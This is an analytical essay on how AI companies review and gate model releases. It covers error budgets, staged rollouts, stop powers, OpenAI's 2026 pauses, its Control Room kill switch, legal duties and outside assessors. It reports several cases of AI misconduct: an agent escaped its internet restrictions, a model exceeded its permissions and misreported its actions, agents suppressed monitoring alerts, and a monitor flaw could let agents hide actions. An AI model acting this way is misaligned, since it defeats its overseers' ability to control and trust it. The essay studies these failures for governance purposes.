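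Chan's argument against making every engineer think like a security expert also applies to champions. He would rather make the tools safe for a complete beginner than make people responsible for something outside their expertise. In his early years at Netflix, engineers stayed for an average of only 18 to 24 months, so the company soon lost much of what it had taught them. If champions needed six months of training, as Google's launch engineers did, and stayed for two years, a quarter of them would be trainees at any time. Most champions should need much less training, especially if they can get help when a question comes up. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) lists a move from traditional security training towards this "just-in-time" kind among its main trends.

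Independence is harder to preserve. A champion who reports to the head of the product may have to delay a launch led by the person who decides their pay and promotion. Even an honest champion can easily give a colleague the benefit of the doubt in an unclear case, and a central reviewer may never hear about it.

A company can reduce the pressure on champions by giving the central team a say in their appraisals and letting them escalate a case without their manager's consent. Champions could also review each other's products, although they would then lose some of the local knowledge that made them useful. The central team should re-examine a random sample of champions' approvals. Even with these measures, champions would still be less independent than Google's launch engineers, who worked for the reliability organisation, so champions are better suited to routine releases than to a new model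 with dangerous abilities.

### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, let teams release often without arguing over each release. They agree on a target for how well a service should work, called a service level objective, and treat the failures it allows as a budget. The team can keep releasing while some of the budget is left.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a policy for an imaginary mobile game that releases new server software every day. The target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, so if the game receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. Once the game has used up that budget, the team must stop releasing anything except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation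 and at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the numbers or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

The budget changes the incentives behind bypasses. Normally the product team gains from a quick release while the reliability team deals with any outage it causes. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that an error budget makes this conflict between speed and stability explicit. A team that breaks its service too often loses the right to release, so it has its own reason to test properly. This release freeze is meant to be rare, and Google Cloud (2018) says it can be seen as a last resort.

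For some safety problems, a company could set a budget, meaning a small number of failures it will tolerate, such as rude answers or wrongly refused requests. A product team could then release without individual approval while it stayed below that number. Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists what has to be in place first. Everyone with a stake in the product must approve the target, the people responsible for meeting it must agree that it is achievable, and the organisation must commit to acting on the result rather than only reporting it.

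A safety budget would also need a reliable count, which is much harder to get for bad answers than for failed requests. A server can record every request it fails to handle, but somebody has to judge whether an answer was misleading. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations in four weeks and a budget of 100 bad ones, and reviewers read 10,000 at random. They would expect to find one bad conversation if the product were exactly on budget and two if it were at twice the budget. If the company froze releases whenever reviewers found three or more, it would freeze a product that was exactly on budget 8% of the time and catch one at twice the budget only 32% of the time. Automated judges could read far more conversations, but the company would have to know how often the judges were wrong.

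Teams would also have a reason to dispute what counts as a bad answer, or to avoid looking for bad answers, so the central team should count them. A freeze can also cause a queue. If a fault in a shared model stopped all twenty teams for four weeks, 24 releases could arrive together when the freeze ended. Even with tiering, the reviewers would need about 50 working days to clear the 12 higher-risk releases on top of their normal work.

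The error budget for the worst harms should be zero, because a budget limits harm only after some has happened. According to O'Reilly's account of Google's method, 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, with exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google now makes exceptions in its own products too. Its engineers wrote in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that error budgets had worked well for simple web services but that some losses, such as privacy breaches, "must never occur".

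Google looks for such losses in advance with a safety engineering method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers list the ways each part of a system could give a dangerous instruction, including when every part works as designed but one has received wrong information. Each analysis takes weeks of engineers' time, and together the analyses have found hundreds of possible failures. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on the method. An AI company could use it on an agent with access to customers' bank accounts, but it would be impractical for every change to a chatbot's tone.

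Launch reviews remain useful alongside a budget, because a new product has no record of failures to count. Whenever a team cut corners to launch sooner, Google's launch engineers had to tell everyone concerned what might fail and how likely it was. They also limited the review's growth. At one time a new question on the launch checklist needed a vice president's approval, and later each question had to be justified, ideally by an earlier launch disaster. A safety team could copy the first rule directly. It should be more careful with the second, because it can't wait for a disaster before adding a question about the most serious risks.

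### Fixed dates and reserved testing time

When twenty teams choose their own launch dates, three releases arrive for review on some days and none on others. A company can space them out by giving each team a review slot. In the example without tiers, evenly spaced submissions would cut the average time in review from 20 days to about 10, with the same number of reviewers and releases. Giving every team the same date would increase the average time, because all the releases would arrive at once.

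A slot also lets the company reserve time for testing. For instance, it could require a final version 20 working days before release, in line with the EU's code of practice. This doesn't have to make releases less frequent. By Little's law, a company that released a model every week and tested each for four weeks would have four versions in testing at any time. It would need enough testers for all four, and each model would be four weeks old when customers got it.

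The reserved time is useful only if the release date moves when the model changes. A rule that restarted this period after any significant change would have given METR time to rerun its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after the late news of a possible bug. But a developer who found a fault on day 18 would then have to choose between fixing it and keeping the launch date. A company can shorten the delay by repeating only the tests that the fix might affect, plus a random selection of the others.

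Missing a slot may be expensive enough to tempt a team to bypass review. With monthly slots, a team that missed one would wait another 20 working days, which would cost $200,000 in the earlier example, while the expected penalty for skipping review was $100,000. With weekly slots, the team would lose $50,000 and would do better to wait.

Some launch dates can't move. Google's website for tracking Santa Claus had to work on Christmas Eve, and on that night in 2011 the service that supplied its satellite images received 25 times its normal peak traffic. Google's engineers had built switches to shut off parts of the site if it threatened other services, which they called "Make-children-cry switches". Most launches are less demanding. When a feature is due to be announced in a conference speech, Google suggests preparing a spare slide that says it will arrive over the next few days, in case it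 isn't ready. An AI company can prepare a fallback too, as OpenAI did when it kept an earlier, tested version of GPT-4o ready.

A waiting period can also pass without anyone checking anything. In 2021 an automated system at Google wrongly calculated that an important internal service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. Google's software delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no warning. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage. Reserved testing time needs a named person who knows that it has begun and what they have to finish before it ends.

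### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users, watches for problems and gradually offers it to the rest. If something goes wrong, it rolls back to the previous version. Google launches very few things to everyone at once. New server software goes first to a few machines in one data centre, then to all the machines there, and then to the rest of the world. If problems appear during the first stage, Google's tools typically remove the new software automatically. For new features, Google often starts with 1% to 10% of users, and it can withdraw each feature separately.

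Releasing in stages shortens the review before the first release, because some tests can happen while a small group is using the product. It also limits the harm from whatever the reviewers missed. Suppose a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000 and the product handles a million conversations a day. The fault would spoil 100 conversations a day in a full release, but about one a day in a first stage with 1% of users. If the company noticed every case, it would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once in three days of that first stage.

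If only one in ten of the affected users complained, reaching the same confidence would take 30 days. A company that moves to the next stage after a weekend without complaints has learnt very little about rare faults, and even less about faults that people enjoy, like ChatGPT's flattery, or that take months to do damage. Before each stage, the company should write down what it is looking for and how long it would take to find it.

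A rollback works only while the company controls the software. Google could usually fix Gmail within hours or days, but it had to rethink its launch checklist for Android because it couldn't fix software on other people's phones as quickly. Publishing a model's weights is a more extreme case, because the company can't recall the copies. Agents pose a similar problem even on the company's own servers, since a rollback doesn't undo the emails they have already sent. For an agent, it may make more sense to release its abilities in stages than to release it to a few users at a time. The company could give everyone an assistant that reads a calendar and drafts replies, but let it send them or spend money only after the company has seen enough of the drafts.

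A small first stage doesn't make a dangerous ability safe either, because one malicious user may be enough to cause harm. Companies can start with trusted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but those users are less likely than the public to reveal how people would misuse the model. A small trial is still a release, and Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the joint safety board's review. A company that wants quick trials should therefore give them their own lighter review, with a limit on the number of users and a person who can end the trial.

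### Matching the design to the delay

A company needs to know why its releases are waiting before choosing among these designs. Tiers won't shorten a ten-day laboratory test, for example, and a reserved testing period won't help a team that has been waiting a week for someone to run a routine check.

| Design | Cause of delay it treats | New risk it brings |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk tiers** | Low-risk releases take up reviewers who are already close to their limit | A risky release ends up in the low tier |
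| **Automated review** | Experts spend hours on forms and routine cases | Software applies old rules to a new danger, or the company cuts too many reviewers |
| **Self-service checks** | Teams wait for central staff to run standard tests | Teams tune their products to a known test or repeat it until they pass |
| **Champions** | Central staff have too little time, or have to learn about each product first | Champions answer to the person who wants to launch |
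| **Error budgets** | Teams with good records need approval for every release | Harm comes before the freeze, and small samples miss it |
| **Fixed dates with reserved testing time** | Releases arrive in bunches, and late changes use up the testing period | Missing a date costs so much that a team skips the review |
| **Staged release with rollback** | Reviewers try to find every fault before anyone uses the product | The first users suffer the harm, and the company may be unable to undo it |

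## Who can stop a release, and what makes the decision hold?

Risk tiers and reserved testing time help only if somebody is able and willing to hold back a release that fails its tests. An adviser can recommend holding it back, someone with a veto can block it, and someone with an emergency stop can halt work already running. OpenAI has people with each of these powers, and it stopped work often enough in 2026 for outsiders to see some of them in use.

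### Advice, veto and emergency stop

OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. But when OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent in 2024, it gave the committee the power to delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

The difference between advice, a veto and an emergency stop matters most when people disagree or run out of time. Advisers can't stop a release if they haven't persuaded the chief executive by launch day, but a committee with doubts can delay it by using its veto. An emergency stop halts the work first, and people argue about it afterwards.

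A veto is useful only if the person holding it hears about the release in time. OpenAI's board once believed that a group of features had all been through the safety process when only one had, and directors won't block something they think reviewers have cleared. Directors also need to understand what they are reviewing. According to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Zico Kolter, a professor, was leading OpenAI's safety committee in late 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee like this can probably examine a few major launches a year, but not every change to a chatbot.

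Emergency stops have to work much faster, so staff need to be able to use them without asking the board. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for research staff. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the work, even without proof that anything is wrong, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

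This is a sensible default, because a short pause costs little compared with a serious breach. Suppose an alarm takes an hour to investigate, pausing for that hour costs $50,000, and a breach would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is greater than 1 in 200.

A month after OpenAI published the rule, its staff were slow to stop a run. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the monitoring software raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this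 alert, the staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They had the power to stop the run but weren't sure that they should, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone resisted stopping it.

### Reporting lines, pay and protection for dissent

People may not use a formal power because of uncertainty, or because using it may annoy the people who decide their future. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid conflict with the chief executive. An OpenAI spokesperson said that rotating the group's leadership balanced continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

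Obsolete also reports that OpenAI changed the head of its Preparedness team twice in less than a year without a public announcement. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025 and announced that he was now an "intern" on a healthcare team. Candela's move sounds voluntary, and neither case is evidence that OpenAI punished someone for blocking a launch. But a reviewer needs some standing with executives to tell them to wait, and each new head has to build that standing again.

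Pay can also discourage objections, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. A reviewer with $2 million of shares gains $20,000 if a launch raises the share price by 1%, and objecting puts that gain at risk. Performance appraisals can have the same effect even where nobody owns shares. Suppose a reviewer holds back ten releases in a year, two of which would have caused serious harm. The company sees ten delays and no disasters, and may conclude that the reviewer is too cautious unless it records the problems found during the delays.

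In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about a more direct threat to employees' pay. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that under confidentiality agreements, people who spoke out could lose shares they had already earned. The signers wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. According to Sam Altman in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, that May OpenAI had removed the clauses on staying silent and revoking stock options.

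The question of retaliation arose again around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate July's breach of Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach, said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

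OpenAI replied that all three had more than once broken clear rules on sensitive information, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators.

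Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if the company had good reasons, the dismissals could discourage other reviewers, since most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't see the evidence either. Korbak believed he was fired for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A company could still fire people with a role in safety reviews, but it could protect them and reduce such suspicion by giving written reasons and letting a board committee examine the evidence before any dismissal.

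### A working gate or a reaction to incidents?

OpenAI disclosed six occasions between July and September 2026 when it paused work on its models or held one back. The earliest appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Employees' access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that the existing tests had missed | Limited access returned, with new tests and closer monitoring |
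| After the July breach | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | Staff decided job by job what could resume |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models meant for release | The breach and the Astra results | The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
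| September | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | The agent that got round its internet restrictions | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | OpenAI cancelled the release |

The pause of 7 August looks most like a rule working as intended. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out that level for Astra. The company announced the pause the next day without waiting for proof. It had written the rule long before it had the results.

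However, OpenAI may have missed an earlier reason to apply the same rule. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but one expert told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading, the models behind it had already reached the Critical level, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. The wording is open to dispute, since a Critical model must be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. A threshold this vague is a weak gate, because executives can dispute whether a model has crossed it just when stopping would be most expensive.

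OpenAI acknowledged that both the breach and the Astra results led to the two-week training pause. September's pause was plainly a reaction to an incident, although the run's safety case, written in advance, helped to show what had gone wrong. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so once the model did, the argument for letting it run no longer held. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model.

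OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety testing can stop a release, because the company acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and announced the cancellation a day before its developer conference.

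But OpenAI also gave up unusually little by cancelling the release. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The system card for GPT-6.2 came out about seven weeks later. Releasing a deceptive model would also have been very embarrassing that autumn, when regulators and newspapers were already examining the company. Both press accounts attribute the cancellation to OpenAI as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, the board committee insisted on it, or executives made the decision themselves.

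OpenAI's release gate seems to have worked at least once, but the company mostly tightened its controls on internal research after something had gone wrong. A harder test would be whether it held back a flagship model with no recent incident and a competitor about to launch.

Companies can also weaken a commitment to stop before it applies. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain abilities, but it softened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that would require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may be right, but a company that did need to pause would be tempted to make the same argument.

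### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." After the July breach, staff examined each research workload to decide whether it could resume. The company moved safety and alignment work first, and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new standards.

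A pause like this creates a queue all at once. Suppose it stops 100 workloads and engineers can move five a day. The last workload waits 20 days, and the average wait is 10.5 days. If 20 of the workloads are safety research and go first, they wait an average of 2.5 days, while the other 80 wait an average of 12.5. Putting safety research first shifts the waiting to other work without changing the overall average.

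OpenAI had a good reason for this order. It wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before it began its largest training run. Safety research could supply that evidence, so putting safety researchers last would have delayed everyone. The order also gives other teams a reason to describe their work as safety research, so somebody outside those teams has to check whether it is.

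Monitoring continually used computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% on top of the model use it covered, though the figure varied greatly between workloads. If the company monitored everything without buying more computers, it could do about 17% less work. The effect on waiting could be much larger. In the earlier example, reviewers were busy 80% of the time and a release spent an average of four days in review. If a computing cluster behaved the same way and every job took 20% longer, it would be busy 96% of the time and the average would rise to 24 days. A company can avoid most of that delay by adding computers before it turns on the monitoring, which is easier than finding additional expert reviewers.

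In Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said that slowing down for safety would be "well worth" the cost, but that it did not mean stopping.

### Building the requirement into shared infrastructure

xAI had a rule that someone must review changes to Grok's prompt, but at least one person could publish a change without a review. OpenAI's Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026, makes some of its own rules harder to ignore. Any research job that uses a model as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. The software that runs the models checks this number before it produces any output. If somebody has stopped the job, it gets no more output.

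Skipping a review can therefore stop a job from running, whereas breaking an ordinary rule might only get the team into trouble later. A team that registers no safety case has no model to work with. A determined researcher might still try to run a model outside the system, so OpenAI continually checks for that, as The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

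OpenAI put the check in a shared layer because its research code is decentralised and changes often. If every project had its own stop mechanism, central staff would have to inspect each one, and do so again after every rewrite. If there were 200 projects and each mechanism had a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 13%. The shared software that runs the models has far fewer routes through it, so a small team can maintain the check.

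A stop takes effect within 35 seconds, far quicker than the two and a half hours in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, someone or something still has to decide to intervene. A researcher or a monitoring system can give the instruction, so the decision doesn't have to go up to an executive, but people who are confused about whether to stop can lose hours before the instruction is given. CIOL adds that OpenAI has given no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

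Control Room can check that a job has an approved safety case, but not that the case is correct. The September training run had a safety case that contained a false assumption. Approval also becomes a new bottleneck. If researchers start 1,000 jobs a week and each needs its own case, reviewers will either fall behind or approve cases without reading them closely. If one case can cover many similar jobs, and only 1% of jobs need a new one, reviewers will get ten cases a week. But researchers will then be tempted to attach an old case to a job that it doesn't quite fit. A random check of registered jobs could show how often this happens.

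The drawback of a shared gate is that its failure can stop everything behind it. If Control Room fails, it rejects every request until it is working again. By mid-November this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and during those hours even researchers with flawless safety cases would have to wait. Customers should notice little, because Control Room covers research and OpenAI has separate tools for withdrawing models from public use.

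If OpenAI had let work continue during an outage, anyone who disabled Control Room would also have disabled the check. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to stop models that may try to escape their controls. But stopping work means that a long outage just before a deadline could lead managers to demand an exemption. The company should decide in advance who may grant one and for which work, so that it doesn't invent the rule under pressure.

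### Legal duties at release

A law is harder for a company to change than its own software or rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part that outside evaluators played. If they make an important change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

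The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must prepare a report on the model for the EU's AI Office. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under powers that were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission is also the only outside body discussed here with something close to an emergency power to stop a model, because it can restrict or withdraw one.

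These fines deter some companies much more than others. The team in the earlier example, which lost $10,000 for each day of delay, would wait up to 10 days rather than skip review. If skipping review also broke SB 53 and carried a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine, which the company charged to the team, the team would wait up to 35 days. But if delay cost $10 million a day, as it might for a flagship model, the expected fine would equal 36 minutes of delay. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a one-in-four chance of the maximum European fine would equal 15 days of delay at that same daily cost.

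SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its published rules, but not for doing something those rules permit. If a framework lets the chief executive reject the safety group's advice, an override may be lawful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with its legal duties, while OpenAI describes its *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond the law, so bypassing one of those extra practices might not violate SB 53 either. The governance framework also covers internal use of a model only where the risk comes from the model evading human oversight.

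SB 53 also protects some of the people who might report a bypass. It bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public and report it to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. None of the accounts of October's dismissals shows whether the three researchers would qualify for this protection. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and that explanation would be central to any retaliation dispute.

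Both sets of rules add work just before launch. A company covered by SB 53 would find it harder to defend a late model card, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it might argue that a preview was mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment. If safety reviewers have to write the legal reports too, their queue will grow. Companies can avoid much of this by hiring other people to write the reports and recording test results from the start in the form the reports need.

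### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its internal testing. The complaint alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta's office called the Hugging Face breach one of at least 80 cyber incidents and accused OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries. It said the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. No court has yet tested these claims.

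OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The state wants a court to order secure testing environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state calls risky. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting only the 80 incidents would bring it to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting every person the company had misled would bring it to $2.5 billion if there were a million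 of them.

Even without a large penalty, the case could make executives more careful about going ahead despite a warning. The two employees who emailed them about poor monitoring before the breach left the kind of written record that lawyers can request. But managers may respond by discouraging written warnings. Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. A court could counter that by giving companies credit for problems they found and disclosed themselves.

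If the state wins the changes it wants, research might have to wait for approved environments, as it did in August, although the suit doesn't add a review that every release must pass. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its systems, so the extra delay might be small for OpenAI and larger for competitors that copied the requirements.

### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI piloted embedded assessment on a small scale before it announced its four outside assessors in November. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds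 of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults a company's own staff have missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the assessors published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it had removed.

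The new programme has better terms, at least for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

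Among the other firms, METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

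Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, approves which researchers and material Transluce can use, and gave METR a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these limits come from the published terms. Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices and welcomed the programme, but agreed that Altman had promised more.

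Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore couldn't report a skipped review privately through Apollo, and after October's dismissals, some might not try. OpenAI says it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally, but that process doesn't protect the person who told them.

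The assessors still make some bypasses riskier, because people who don't depend on a launch can examine training records and may publish what they find. They can't veto a release, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for their reports. They therefore don't lengthen the release queue, except through the staff time needed to answer their questions, but their findings may come too late. At the recent pace of a new main model about every 11 weeks, OpenAI could release one or two during Apollo's four months. OpenAI could give the assessors more influence by agreeing to hold back a model until they finished with it, but the launch date would then depend on how quickly six people could work.
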